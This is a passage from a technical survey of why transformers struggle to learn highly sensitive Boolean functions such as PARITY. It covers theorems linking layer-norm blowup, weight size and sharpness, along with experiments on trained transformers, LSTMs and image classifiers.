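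They then compared PARITY on 40 bits with a sparse version, the parity of only 4 of those bits. Each training set had 30,000 strings.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | 40 | struggled even to fit the training data | learned it easily |
| Parity of 4 of the 40 bits | 4 | learned it almost perfectly | fitted the training data, but guessed on new strings |

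All strings in this experiment had the same length, so unfamiliar positions can't explain why transformers failed on the full parity.

Transformers also learned the sparse parity despite wrong labels. When Bhattamishra and colleagues reversed 5 to 20 per cent of the training labels, transformers still reached perfect accuracy on new, correctly labelled strings. With 10 per cent of the labels reversed, their training accuracy levelled off at about 90 per cent, as it would for a network that computes the correct function. In some cases, transformers began to memorize the wrong labels after much longer training. LSTMs memorized the training labels and did no better than chance on new strings.

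The results were similar for other sparse functions. In one test, the researchers picked 5 of 50 bits, assigned a random output to each of the 32 combinations of those bits, and reversed 10 per cent of the labels. Transformers learned all ten functions made this way, while LSTMs stayed below 75 per cent accuracy on new strings.

This advantage had limits. Transformers failed to learn the parity of 5 bits out of 100, and with only 1,000 training strings they memorized the examples of 4-bit parity instead of learning the function. For strings of up to 20 bits, both types of network could learn full and sparse parity. They performed about equally well on versions of the sparse tasks with strings of varying length.

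### Low degree and distance to another label

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) describes a related preference for functions of low degree, whose Fourier expansions contain no large subsets. Suppose the correct function is x₁x₂x₃, with bits coded as 1 and −1, but every training string has x₁ = 1. The simpler function x₂x₃ then fits the training data equally well. The paper calls the simplest fit the minimum degree-profile interpolator, which puts as little weight as possible on the largest subsets, then on the next largest, and so on. Here it is x₂x₃, which is wrong on every string with x₁ = −1.

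Hahn and Rofin cite the paper's experiments as evidence that networks favour low-degree functions on inputs missing from the training data. That preference is closely related to a preference for low sensitivity, since degree and average sensitivity both depend on the sizes of the subsets. In the example, choosing x₂x₃ lowers both from 3 to 2. But the two measures can differ widely. MAJORITY on 101 bits has degree 101 and an average sensitivity of about 8.

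De Palma and colleagues found in 2019 that random feedforward networks, which have no attention, also favour simple functions. They studied how many bits of a typical string must flip to change its label. Araya, Datres and Kutyniok (2025) recount in *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple* that, for deep ReLU networks and strings of n bits, this distance is roughly √n, up to logarithmic factors. MAJORITY behaves similarly, since a random string is on average about 0.4√n flips from a tie. For PARITY, the distance is always 1. Because the distance is the smallest number of flips that changes the label, even an adversary would usually have to flip many bits of a long string to change a random network's output.

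### What the experiments left unexplained

By 2023, theories of what transformers can compute did not match what they learn. Hahn and Rofin show that PARITY has simple solutions in several formal models of transformers, including RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate attention. Those models don't explain why transformers struggle with PARITY, while Hahn's bound makes even FIRST look hard.

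The tendency of random networks to compute insensitive functions was suggestive, but it didn't explain why transformers struggle to learn PARITY either. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite evidence that training finds a given function about as often as you would find it by drawing random weights until they fit the data. If so, functions that are rare among random transformers should also be hard to learn. But LSTMs with ordinary starting weights also have low sensitivity, and they learn PARITY easily. Rumelhart and colleagues showed in 1986 that feedforward networks can also learn it for strings of a fixed length.

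Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the bias toward low sensitivity does not directly explain why transformers learn sparse parities, and they could not explain why LSTMs fail to learn them. When they trained both types of network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the transformers did not end up with lower sensitivity than the LSTMs.

It was also unclear why random transformers favour insensitive functions, a question that Kövér and colleagues' 2026 theorem addresses. Chiang and Cholak had found extreme fragility in only one PARITY transformer, which they had built themselves. No one had yet shown that every transformer computing PARITY on long strings must be similarly fragile, or that this fragility makes training fail.

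## The 2024 trade-off between weight size and layer normalization

Chiang and Cholak built a network by hand in which layer norm amplifies a small parity signal into a confident answer. In 2024 Hahn and Rofin proved that every transformer that computes a highly sensitive function of long strings needs such amplification, either from large weights or from layer norm dividing by small standard deviations. For PARITY, the amplification needed grows with the length of the string.

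### Normalization factors and blowup

With σ² again for the variance of the activations at one position, the normalization factor is the reciprocal of the number that layer norm divides by:

N = 1 / √(σ² + ε)

When ε is zero, a spread of 0.02 gives a factor of 50, and a spread of 5 gives a factor of 0.2, which shrinks differences.

Every layer normalizes a separate vector at each position. To get a single number for an input string x, Hahn and Rofin take the largest factor in each layer, add 1 for technical reasons, and multiply the results over all L layers:

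Blowup(x) = (1 + largest N in layer 1) · … · (1 + largest N in layer L)

If the largest factors in a two-layer network are 10 and 50, the blowup is 11 · 51 = 561. These factors may occur at positions irrelevant to the answer, so a high blowup makes strong magnification possible but does not prove that any occurs.

### The inequality

The theorem compares blowup with sensitivity one string at a time. If a transformer computes f and has H attention heads in each layer, then for all but a fraction H/n² of the strings of length n,

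s(x, f) / (C · √(n log n)) ≤ Blowup(x)² + the average of Blowup² over the n neighbours of x

Here log is the natural logarithm, and C is a number calculated from the network's weights and embeddings. Averaging over all strings gives the first main result of the 2024 paper:

C · (mean of Blowup²) ≥ (average sensitivity of f) / √(n log n) − H/n

The last term is tiny for long strings. If the average sensitivity grows faster than √(n log n), the right-hand side grows without limit, so C or the blowup must grow too.

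C has two parts. One grows exponentially with the size of the attention weights in all layers after the first. The other grows polynomially with the sizes of the remaining weight matrices, the embeddings and the position vectors.

### Why influence has to be restored

The proof traces the effect of a flipped bit through the network. In the first layer, the attention score between two positions depends only on those positions and the bits they hold. The positions can be ranked by the highest score each can receive. In a random string, both bit values are common, so well over a quarter of the positions ranked above the q-th will usually hold the bit that gives them their higher score. Attention is divided among all of these positions and the q-th, which limits the q-th to roughly 4/q of the total. The sum of 4/q over all n positions is about 4 log n.

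Flipping a bit can change the attention only by about the share of attention its position receives. The changes from flipping each of the n bits in turn therefore add up to order log n, when they might have added up to order n. This holds however large the first layer's attention weights are.

The theorem has to exempt a small fraction of strings, as an example from Hahn and Rofin shows. Their layer looks for a 1 anywhere in the string, with an attention score of log n for each 1 and −log n for each 0. In a string of 100 zeros, every position gets 1 per cent of the attention. Changing any one of them to a 1 gives it 99 per cent, so all 100 bits are highly influential. But in a typical string, about 50 ones already share the attention, so one more or one fewer makes little difference.

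In later layers, the attention scores may depend on many bits at once, so the ranking argument fails. The proof instead uses a worst-case bound, under which each layer can increase a bit's influence by at most a factor exponential in that layer's attention weights. Some increase of this kind is possible. For example, suppose a network has computed a weak parity signal at one position and its negative at another. A further layer with very large attention weights could use the signal to choose which position to attend to, and so give a confident answer.

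Layer norm is the other way to increase influence. When a bit flips, the change in a normalized vector depends on the spread before and after the flip, so the limit contains the normalization factors of both the original string and the flipped one. These factors lead to the squared blowup and the neighbours' average. The factor √n comes from the last step, which uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate the neighbours' blowups from the influences of the bits.

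### PARITY, MAJORITY and FIRST

The table gives the right-hand side of the averaged inequality, without the small last term.

| Function | 100 bits | 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 4.7 | 33 |
| MAJORITY | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| FIRST | 0.047 | 0.0033 |

For PARITY, the requirement becomes seven times as large. If the network only just met the requirement at 100 bits and its weights stayed the same, its typical blowup would have to grow by a factor of √7, or about 2.7.

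FIRST needs no growth because its output depends on only one bit. Its attention score for the first position must rise with log n, but that can happen in the first layer, whose attention weights don't count towards C.

MAJORITY needs no growth on average either. Near a tie, however, about half the bits are pivotal, and the string-by-string version of the theorem requires a blowup of 2.4 at 100 bits and 16 at 10,000. The blowup on such strings or their neighbours must therefore grow roughly as the fourth root of the length, unless the weights grow. The theorem exempts too few strings to avoid this, since with 101 bits and two heads it exempts at most 0.02 per cent of strings, while about 16 per cent are one vote from a tie.

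These numbers show how the requirement grows, but not how large it is for any real network, because the proof's constants are very generous. For a transformer with 128 activations per position and two heads, the size used in most of the 2024 experiments, the definition of C makes it at least about 170,000. The blowup is always above 1, so the left-hand side is already far above 33. By this calculation, the inequality could not constrain such a network until strings reached several hundred billion bits. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their results describe the limit of very long inputs and that tight bounds for finite lengths are still missing.

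### Large weights without normalization

Later work shows that a one-layer transformer without layer norm can't compute PARITY on long inputs, whatever its weights. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that the average sensitivity of such a transformer is at most √n times a power of log n. MAJORITY's average sensitivity is close to this limit, while PARITY's is far above it. The limit holds because each number an attention head produces is a ratio of two weighted sums of the bits. The network's answer therefore depends on the signs of a fixed number of low-degree polynomials in the bits, and a theorem by Kane limits how often flipping a bit changes such a sign.

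The limit assumes that the part of the network after the attention has a fixed size. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) lets that part be any ratio of polynomials and proves that the number of heads times the ratio's degree must grow in proportion to the length of the string.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues built a four-layer transformer for PARITY that has no layer norm and still answers confidently on long strings. It magnifies differences through attention. If the string has k ones, the attention score of position k exceeds all the others by an amount that grows as n⁶, so nearly all the attention falls on that position, whose vector shows whether k is odd or even. This works only if ones are fairly rare, so the network first splits the string into a fixed number of sparser strings and combines their parities at the end.

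The position vectors contain large entries, such as i¹⁰ for position i, which is 10²⁰ at position 100. Since C includes the size of these vectors, it grows with the length of the string, as the trade-off requires for a network that can't use normalization.

### Weight size and blowup in trained networks

If C falls to a hundredth of its value, the blowup must rise tenfold to allow the same sensitivity, because the inequality contains the square of the blowup. C is exponential in the attention weights, so each equal reduction in those weights divides C by the same factor. Hahn and Rofin therefore expected the size of the weights to trade off against the logarithm of the blowup. For PARITY, they also expected the whole trade-off to shift upwards as the input gets longer.

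They tested this by training two-layer transformers on PARITY, MAJORITY, FIRST and MEAN, which returns the average of the bits. They trained each network on strings of a single length. They drew the weight decay at random between 0 and 0.4 and the learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.0005 to get networks with different combinations of weight size and blowup. They measured the combined norm of all the weights except the position vectors, and discarded networks whose mean squared error stayed above 0.001.

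For all four functions, networks with smaller weights had larger blowups. On 5-bit strings, PARITY looked much like the other functions. At 10, 15 and 20 bits, PARITY networks had larger weights than other networks with the same blowup, and the gap grew with length. The other functions showed no visible change with length.

The shift for PARITY is better evidence for the theory than the trade-off itself. The trade-off also appears for MEAN and FIRST, which need no magnification, so it may have a simpler cause. Like batch norm, layer norm gives the same output when its whole input shrinks by the same factor, provided ε is negligible, but its normalization factor rises. Weight decay can therefore raise the blowup of almost any transformer without changing the function it computes.

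The training curves for PARITY on 25 bits fit both explanations. Averaged over 39 successful runs, the loss stayed high for a while and then fell suddenly to nearly zero. The blowup made a small but sharp jump at the same moment, as expected if the network needed magnification to become sensitive. After the network had learned the function, the weights kept shrinking in runs with weight decay, and the blowup grew exponentially. This later growth had no significant effect on sharpness, so a rising blowup doesn't necessarily make a network more fragile to changes in its weights.

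### What epsilon allows

These experiments used PyTorch, which sets ε to 0.00001 by default. At that value, N can't exceed 1/√0.00001, or about 316, however small the spread is.

For strings of a given length, extra layers can make up for this. On 999 bits, Chiang and Cholak's network outputs 0.0000015 or −0.0000015. Suppose several layers in a row only normalize this number and its negative. A direct calculation gives the following sizes.

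| Normalizations | Size of the output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000015 |
| 1 | 0.00048 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.9998 |

For a string of about a million bits, the output starts at 0.0000000000015 and needs five normalizations to reach 0.98. Because the starting output shrinks with the square of the string's length, each further normalization allows strings about 18 times as long.

A real transformer has a fixed number of layers, so at some length the magnification runs out. Kövér and colleagues give the limit as

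Blowup(x) ≤ (1 + 1/√ε)^L

which is about 100,000 for two layers. The requirement for PARITY grows without end, so a network with fixed weights and a positive ε can't meet it at every length. They also prove a stronger result. If the network must always answer with at least some fixed margin of confidence, then for long enough strings it can't compute any function whose output ever changes, including FIRST and MAJORITY. The reason is that, once the blowup has a ceiling, a single flip again changes the output by at most order 1/n.

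The margin matters here because Chiang and Cholak's network computes parity correctly at every length, but with less confidence as the input gets longer. The requirement that one set of weights work at all lengths also matters, because transformers reliably learn FIRST and MAJORITY at moderate lengths, where the 1/n limit still allows a confident answer.

Kövér and colleagues also find that, with a positive ε and weights within a limited range, the number of functions a given transformer design can compute with a fixed margin has a finite upper bound that does not depend on input length. There are 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions of n bits.

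### From hidden differences to noisy inputs

The theorem gives a condition that a sensitive network has to meet, but a network could meet it by magnifying only the differences needed to compute its function. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a network with a high blowup must also magnify noise in its inputs.

Layer norm can remove noise. Suppose a hidden vector is (0.001, −0.001) when the parity is even and (−0.001, 0.001) when it is odd. If noise changes the even vector to (0.0007, −0.0007), layer norm with ε = 0 still returns (1, −1). If the noise is large enough to reverse the signs, layer norm returns (−1, 1), the same output as for a noiseless odd vector. Layer norm in effect rounds a vector like this, and whether the result is correct depends on the size of the noise relative to the hidden signal.

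In a network that counts ones by averaging, noise becomes larger relative to the effect of a single flip as the input gets longer. With bits coded as 1 and −1, one flip moves the average of 100 inputs by 0.02. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each input moves the average by about 0.01, which is enough to make the count wrong about a third of the time. With 10,000 inputs, a flip moves the average by 0.0002 and the noise moves it by about 0.001, so the count is usually wrong by several ones and its parity is close to a guess. Layer norm doesn't cause this error, but it can make the network confident in the wrong answer. The network could avoid the problem by rounding each input before averaging.

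A direct test would train transformers on PARITY to the same accuracy but with different blowups, then add small errors to the embeddings. Hahn and Rofin perturbed only the weights. The nearest experiments concern rounding errors, which arise inside a network when a computer stores numbers with too few digits. Baek (2025), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, derived a limit on how much layer norm magnifies them:

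(ε + 2σ²) / (σ² + ε)^(3/2)

This expression is always between one and two times the normalization factor N, and it falls as ε rises. In a controlled test with ten values of ε, the measured error also fell steadily as ε rose.

Baek then trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, while comparing its internal results with those of a less precise copy. The worst discrepancy averaged 0.3 per cent when Baek raised ε in layers where the theory predicted large errors from layer norm, and 0.8 per cent when Baek raised it in randomly chosen layers. By the end of training, the discrepancies were nearly the same, at 0.124 and 0.128 per cent. The comparison covered only three runs of each method. It supports the idea that layer norm can magnify errors, but these errors didn't come from the input, and GPT-2 was not computing a function of known sensitivity.

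Small spreads also make it harder to prove that a transformer is robust. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) calculates how far the inputs of a review classifier can move before its label might change. If a possible change would make the spread very small, the calculation has to allow for a very large output. Removing the division from layer norm, while still subtracting the mean, gave significantly larger guaranteed distances. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was slightly lower on one dataset and slightly higher on the other. The classifiers' actual robustness may have differed much less than the guaranteed distances did.

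Evidence from training methods is less direct. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly in a harmful direction, and it can also make image classifiers somewhat more resistant to small adversarial changes. *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (2023) reports that a vision transformer gains similar resistance when the method perturbs only the normalization layers' weights. Those weights are the learned scales and shifts applied after the division, so the result doesn't show how the division itself affects noise.

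In large language models, layer norm may often shrink vectors rather than enlarge them. Many of these models normalize the input to each attention or feedforward step but add the step's output to a running total that they don't normalize. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Sahai and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can make this total grow without limit, and that it may still grow exponentially with depth under weight decay. If the standard deviation of the total's entries reaches 100, layer norm scales them by only 0.01. But the differences between the totals for two inputs may also grow, so a small factor doesn't guarantee that the network suppresses noise.

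## How small weight changes undo a sensitive function

If a transformer computes PARITY by dividing by a tiny spread, enlarging the spread weakens the magnification. In their second main result, Hahn and Rofin prove that a small random change to the weights almost always enlarges it. On long enough strings, the changed network then computes a very different function.

### The theorem

Put all the weights of a transformer T in one long list, leaving out the position vectors, whose number grows with the string. Add a random step of length ρ to the list, and call the changed network T′. Sharpness is then

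sharpness(ρ, n) = average of (T′(x) − T(x))² over all strings x of length n and all steps of length ρ

The theorem assumes that the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and that the number of activations per position, d, is more than 12 times the number of layers, L. Under these conditions,

lim(ρ→0) lim(n→∞) sharpness(ρ, n) ≥ lim(n→∞) (average sensitivity of T)/(2n) − δ

where δ shrinks exponentially as d grows. The limits over n are lower limits, which exist even if the values keep fluctuating. If the outputs are exactly 1 and −1, the 2 in the denominator disappears.

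PARITY has an average sensitivity of n, so for a wide network the right-hand side is close to 1. The changed network is therefore, on average, at least about as far from PARITY as a network that always outputs 0, which has a mean squared distance of 1. A typical Boolean function has an average sensitivity of n/2, which gives a minimum mean squared distance of about ½. For FIRST and MAJORITY, average sensitivity divided by n goes to zero as n grows, and the theorem sets no minimum.

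Real transformers easily meet the condition on width. One version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per position, and 385 activations per position would be enough.

The result also holds when the transformer's weights differ for each input length, as long as C, the measure of weight size in the earlier trade-off, stays bounded. C doesn't include the first layer's attention weights, so the result still applies to PARITY even if those weights are made larger.

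### Why a random nudge removes the sensitivity

Just before each normalization, the network adds a constant, called a bias, to every activation. The proof relies on what happens when the random step changes these biases.

Suppose a vector of 128 activations is v when the parity is even and −v when it is odd, and the spread of v is one millionth. With ε = 0, layer norm magnifies both vectors a million times and returns two opposite vectors with a spread of 1. Now suppose the step adds the same random vector u, with a spread of 0.001, in both cases. Layer norm receives u + v or u − v, divides by about 0.001, and returns two almost identical vectors. The difference between the even and odd outputs is now about a thousandth of what it was.

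The spread could stay tiny only if the nudge happened to cancel the activations already there, which is very unlikely in high dimensions. With three activations of 0 and biases drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the spread falls below 0.01 about once in 2,500 draws and below 0.001 about once in 250,000. Each tenfold reduction in the spread makes such a draw 100 times rarer with three activations, and about 10¹²⁷ times rarer with 128. A string of length n offers only about n² chances for an accidental cancellation, because the proof has to cover n positions in the string and in each of its n neighbours.

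After the nudge, the blowup is therefore very likely to stay below about n^(3L/d). The earlier trade-off contains the square of the blowup and a factor of √(n log n), so the changed network's average sensitivity can grow only about as fast as

n^(½ + 6L/d) · √(log n)

This grows more slowly than n if 6L/d is less than ½, which gives the condition d > 12L. For a network with two layers and 128 activations, the exponent is about 0.59.

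The last step is to show that two functions with such different sensitivities must disagree. For PARITY, this follows from the Fourier expansion. Let c be the coefficient of the parity of all n bits in the changed network's expansion. This term alone adds n·c² to the network's average sensitivity, so c² is at most the average sensitivity divided by n. The mean squared distance between the changed network and PARITY is at least (1 − c)². If the average sensitivity is 1 per cent of n, c is at most 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.81. As strings get longer, the ratio of average sensitivity to n falls towards zero and the minimum distance rises towards 1.

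### The order of the limits

In the theorem, string length goes to infinity while the step size stays fixed, and then the step size goes to zero. Reversing the order would usually make the result zero, because at any given length, a small enough change to the weights barely alters the output.

In Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network, one of the weights tolerates an error of up to 1/(2k) on a string with k ones. An error of 0.0001 is therefore harmless for a string with 1,000 ones but can ruin the answer for a string with 10,000. A small enough error is harmless at any given string length, but any fixed error will matter for some longer strings.

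The theorem therefore gives no number for a fixed length, such as how much a change of 0.001 would affect a PARITY network at 100 bits. It also doesn't give the length at which the network would fail.

Sensitivity to small weight changes helps explain why transformers that learn PARITY on short strings fail on longer ones. A set of weights that works at every length may exist, but training would have to find it exactly. Hahn and Rofin point out that even the slightest deviation can be expected to cause failure on long enough strings.

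### Changes to weights and noise in inputs

The theorem concerns changes to the weights, so it doesn't prove that a sensitive transformer is fragile when its inputs are noisy. The proof keeps the input string fixed and relies on a small change to the biases, which input noise doesn't alter.

A network that rounded its inputs first could resist small input errors, and the theorem would still apply to its weights.

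### Sharpness in trained transformers

Hahn and Rofin tested the prediction on PARITY, MAJORITY, FIRST and MEAN at lengths from 4 to 30. For each function and length, they trained ten two-layer transformers, each from different random weights, with 128 activations per position as in the trade-off experiments. To measure sharpness, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights. The table shows how sharpness changed with length.

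| Function | Change in sharpness per extra bit | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| MAJORITY | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
| FIRST | 0.000064 | 0.16 |
| MEAN | −0.000019 | −0.07 |

Sharpness rose about 28 times as fast for PARITY as for MAJORITY, and nearly 800 times as fast as for FIRST. The small decline for MEAN was not statistically significant. At about 30 bits, the PARITY networks' sharpness was already near 1, the minimum that the theorem gives for infinitely long strings.

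The agreement is striking, but the experiment doesn't test the theorem directly. The theorem's constants are too loose to imply any fragility at such short lengths, and the noise was larger than the tiny steps the theorem covers. The attention matrices of such a network contain about 131,000 weights, so noise of 0.02 on each moves them a total distance of about 7. The experiment shows that PARITY networks become fragile at much shorter lengths than the proof can guarantee.

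For much longer strings, Hahn and Rofin used networks with only four activations per position. They couldn't train comparable networks on PARITY at these lengths. Sharpness increased with length for MAJORITY, whose average sensitivity also grows, but it hardly changed for FIRST and MEAN.

In the 39 successful training runs on 25-bit PARITY described earlier, average sharpness jumped just as the loss dropped steeply, then declined but levelled off well above zero. This timing suggests that training has to find a steep, narrow region of weights before it can solve PARITY. In a longer test of 100,000 training steps, networks trained without weight decay ended up less sharp than those trained with it, but still much sharper than networks trained on insensitive functions.

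### Filling in missing examples

A preference for flat regions should also affect how a transformer labels strings it hasn't seen. Hahn and Rofin tested this with random functions of 10-bit strings, of which there are 1,024. They trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of them, then used it to label all 1,024. Its labels define a new function, which roughly agrees with the original on the training strings but may differ elsewhere.

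These new functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals. The fewer training strings the transformer had seen, the lower the sensitivity, because more functions fit a smaller set of labels.

To compare sharpness fairly, the researchers then trained fresh transformers on all 1,024 strings, some with the original labels and some with the new ones. The networks that fitted the new labels were less sharp. The experiment used ten random functions, ten training sets of each size per function, and five fresh networks for each new function. The results show that transformers tend to learn functions with flatter solutions, but not that flatness is the cause. Insensitive functions may also be easier to learn for other reasons.

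Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their theorem describes the loss landscape, or how the loss varies with the weights, not how training changes the weights. The theorem covers only functions with a single output and only encoders, which are transformers in which every position attends to the whole string. Most current language models are decoders, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Whether the same limits apply to decoders is an open question.

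### Flat solutions for simple functions

The theorem sets no minimum sharpness for insensitive functions, but it doesn't prove they have flat solutions. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) constructs flat solutions for functions whose Fourier expansions have few terms, each involving few input bits.

They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss along every weight. If small random noise with variance σ² is added to each weight of a network that fits its data exactly, the expected loss rises by about σ²/2 times the trace. For a function with ω terms of D bits each, they build a transformer without layer norm whose trace is at most a constant times

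ω · D³

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the string, although ω can't exceed that length.

For each term, the first attention layer gives equal attention to the D bits and averages them, which determines how many are ones. A feedforward step then uses a zigzag function to convert this average into the parity. A term with more bits needs a zigzag with more turns in the same range, which makes the function steeper. By this formula, the bound for the parity of 4 bits is 64 times the bound for FIRST, whether the string has 40 bits or 4,000. For the parity of all n bits, the bound grows with n³. Proving that every PARITY network is sharp requires a lower bound such as Hahn and Rofin's, because this is only an upper bound for one design.

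Lintilhac and Shaikh then trained small transformers on random functions of this kind, with terms of one to five bits. The trained networks were about a hundred times less sharp than the hand-built ones. Functions with five-bit terms were the hardest they could get the networks to learn, and training on them took many times longer than on simpler ones.

Sharpness can be misleading because scaling one layer up and another down changes how a network responds to weight changes but not the function it computes. This is less of a problem for Hahn and Rofin's lower bound, which applies to every choice of weights that computes the function. No fixed rescaling can avoid the bound in the limit.

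### How much weight space a function occupies

Kövér and colleagues extend the analysis from weights near those of a single network to the whole space of possible weights. They limit the weights to a bounded region and require the network's output to have a fixed margin of confidence. The results depend on whether ε in layer norm is positive or zero.

With a positive ε, a network eventually loses every function whose output ever changes. But a positive ε also limits the effect of small changes to the weights. Kövér and colleagues prove that moving the weights a distance r changes the output by at most a constant times r, however long the string is. A small enough change therefore can't turn a confident "even" into "odd" at any length.

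For fixed weights and a positive ε, Hahn and Rofin's theorem therefore still holds, but its lower bound on sharpness goes to zero as n grows, because average sensitivity divided by n does. In practice, the protective constant can be very large. The PARITY networks in the sharpness experiments presumably had a positive ε, yet they were already very fragile at 30 bits.

With ε at zero, some transformers compute PARITY at every length, but Kövér and colleagues show that they are extremely rare. If the weights are drawn evenly from the bounded region, then with probability 1 the network has at least

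n^((d − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length n. Sensitivity zero here means that no single flip turns a confident yes into a confident no, or the reverse. For two layers and 128 activations, the exponent is 26.75. A version of the theorem holds for some Gaussian distributions of the weights.

The proof starts with one fixed string. By the same argument as before, a random bias is very unlikely to leave a tiny spread at any position in the string or its neighbours. The blowup is then small enough that the effect of a single flip fades as the string gets longer and eventually falls below the margin. The probability of an exception shrinks so quickly with length that the argument can cover a huge number of strings at once. The sum of these probabilities over all lengths is also finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, exceptions occur at only finitely many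 lengths.

PARITY has no strings of sensitivity zero, so almost every choice of weights fails to compute it once the strings are long enough. The set of weights that work at all lengths has zero volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has zero area. A random point on the sheet has probability zero of being on the line, even though the line contains infinitely many points.

The theorem also implies that the weights that compute FIRST have zero volume, because FIRST has no strings of sensitivity zero. The same is true of the parity of any fixed set of bits. The theorem doesn't rule out positive volume for MAJORITY, which has exponentially many strings of sensitivity zero, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights that compute it do have positive volume.

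The bias comes from transformers, not simply from how common insensitive strings are among Boolean functions. In a random Boolean function, where a coin toss decides the output for each string, the expected number of strings with sensitivity zero is 1, and the chance of having at least one is about 63 per cent. But a random transformer has many such strings with probability 1, once the strings are long enough.

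### Sensitivity profiles at 100 bits

Kövér and colleagues measured the sensitivity of random transformers on samples of 10,000 strings of 100 bits. They drew the weights in four ways, with 500 measurements for each, and varied the networks' depth and width. In all four cases, the great majority of strings had zero or near-zero sensitivity.

They then trained transformers on 10,000 strings of the same length. Every network trained on FIRST or MAJORITY learned it perfectly, and the sensitivities clustered at the correct values, which are 1 for FIRST and 0 and about 50 for MAJORITY. The networks trained on PARITY were more sensitive on some strings, but none reached the correct value of 100 on every string. Parities of 5 to 50 of the bits gave similar results.

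These experiments support a bias towards insensitive functions, but they can't confirm the theorem because they used a small positive ε, and 100 bits may also be too short. For the two-layer network with 128 activations, the formula gives more insensitive strings than there are strings in total until the length reaches about 206 bits. The theorem therefore can't apply to shorter strings, and the actual threshold may be far higher.

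### FIRST and the case for average sensitivity

The zero-volume theorem puts FIRST and PARITY in the same class, but transformers learn FIRST easily and struggle with PARITY. The theorem therefore can't fully explain what transformers learn in practice.

The two theories treat FIRST differently because they make different assumptions about the weights. Kövér and colleagues keep the weights within the same region at every input length, which rules out the slowly growing attention score that FIRST needs. Hahn and Rofin let the first layer's attention weights grow freely. FIRST needs little growth at practical lengths, so average sensitivity is the better guide to how it differs from PARITY. The number of insensitive strings is more informative about what eventually happens to a single network as its inputs get longer.

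Volume in weight space, measured at a fixed input length, could still explain the difference. A network that computes either function with some margin at 20 bits will normally tolerate a small change to its weights, so both functions occupy some volume at that length. PARITY's volume may be far smaller than FIRST's, or shrink far faster as inputs get longer, but the theorem doesn't compare the two.

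Kövér and colleagues prove that random weights almost never compute sensitive functions like PARITY at all input lengths. This zero-volume result doesn't prove that training must fail, although their paper calls such functions "provably unlearnable" and their plain-language summary compares their region of weight space to "a tiny, hidden valley" that training can't easily reach. They cite research that links a function's volume to how well trained networks generalize, but they acknowledge that training isn't the same as drawing random weights that fit the data.

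*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared average sensitivity with six other theories of what transformers can do. The researchers predicted that a task would be hard if its average sensitivity grew in proportion to input length, and treated all other tasks as easy. They trained small transformers on inputs of up to 256 items and counted a task as solved at a given length if at least one run came within 10 per cent of perfect accuracy, after adjusting for guessing.

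The predictions were right for six of the nine tasks to which the theory applied, including PARITY, MAJORITY and the parity of a few fixed bits. In all three errors, the theory classed a task as easy but the transformers failed to learn it. These tasks were binary addition and two that required the network to look up bits at positions listed in the input and combine them. When the researchers trained transformers on inputs of 8 to 32 items and tested them on longer ones, the predictions were right for five of six tasks.

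The errors show that a function with low average sensitivity can still be hard to learn. This doesn't contradict Hahn and Rofin's theorem, which doesn't guarantee that insensitive functions are easy to learn. The comparison is a weak test of whether high sensitivity makes a function hard, because PARITY was the only highly sensitive task.

Average sensitivity was a worse predictor for large language models. When Altabaa and colleagues gave the tasks to five pretrained models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, it predicted the outcome for only two of seven tasks. The models failed even at MAJORITY, which the small transformers had learned.

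The small transformers failed to fit even their training examples for PARITY. Altabaa and colleagues take this as a sign that the obstacle lies in training rather than in what a transformer can express. Their result is consistent with the idea that the solutions lie in a steep, narrow region of the loss landscape that is hard for training to find, although these networks were decoders, which the sharpness theorem doesn't cover.

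## Noise tests on trained image and language models

Pictures and sentences aren't strings of independent bits, so testing the theory on them requires another definition of sensitivity. Vasudeva and colleagues based theirs on adding random noise to a small part of the input at a time.

### Noise in one patch or one token

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Vasudeva and colleagues add Gaussian noise to one patch, leave the others alone, and check whether the network's label changes. They repeat this for every patch and average over many pictures. If a picture has T patches, then

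sensitivity = average of (number of patches where noise changes the label) / T

This measure is a proportion, so it lies between 0 and 1. On the same scale, with bit flips instead of noise, PARITY has a sensitivity of 1 and FIRST has a sensitivity of 1/n.

Five networks trained on CIFAR-10 had similar accuracy on the training images but very different sensitivities. Three of them rely on convolution, which slides small filters across the image, and have no attention.

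| Network | Type | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | convolution | 0.367 |
| ResNet-18 | convolution | 0.083 |
| ConvMixer | convolution on patches | 0.083 |
| ViT-small | vision transformer | 0.005 |
| ViT-simple | vision transformer | 0.001 |

Noise in a single patch changed DenseNet's label more than a third of the time, but changed ViT-simple's only about once in 700 tries. ConvMixer also cuts images into patches, yet it was as sensitive as ResNet-18, so patches alone don't explain the transformers' low sensitivity. Changing a transformer's depth or number of attention heads had almost no effect on its sensitivity.

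The gap was smaller between two large networks pretrained on ImageNet. At comparable accuracy, a vision transformer had a sensitivity of 0.019, compared with 0.034 for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

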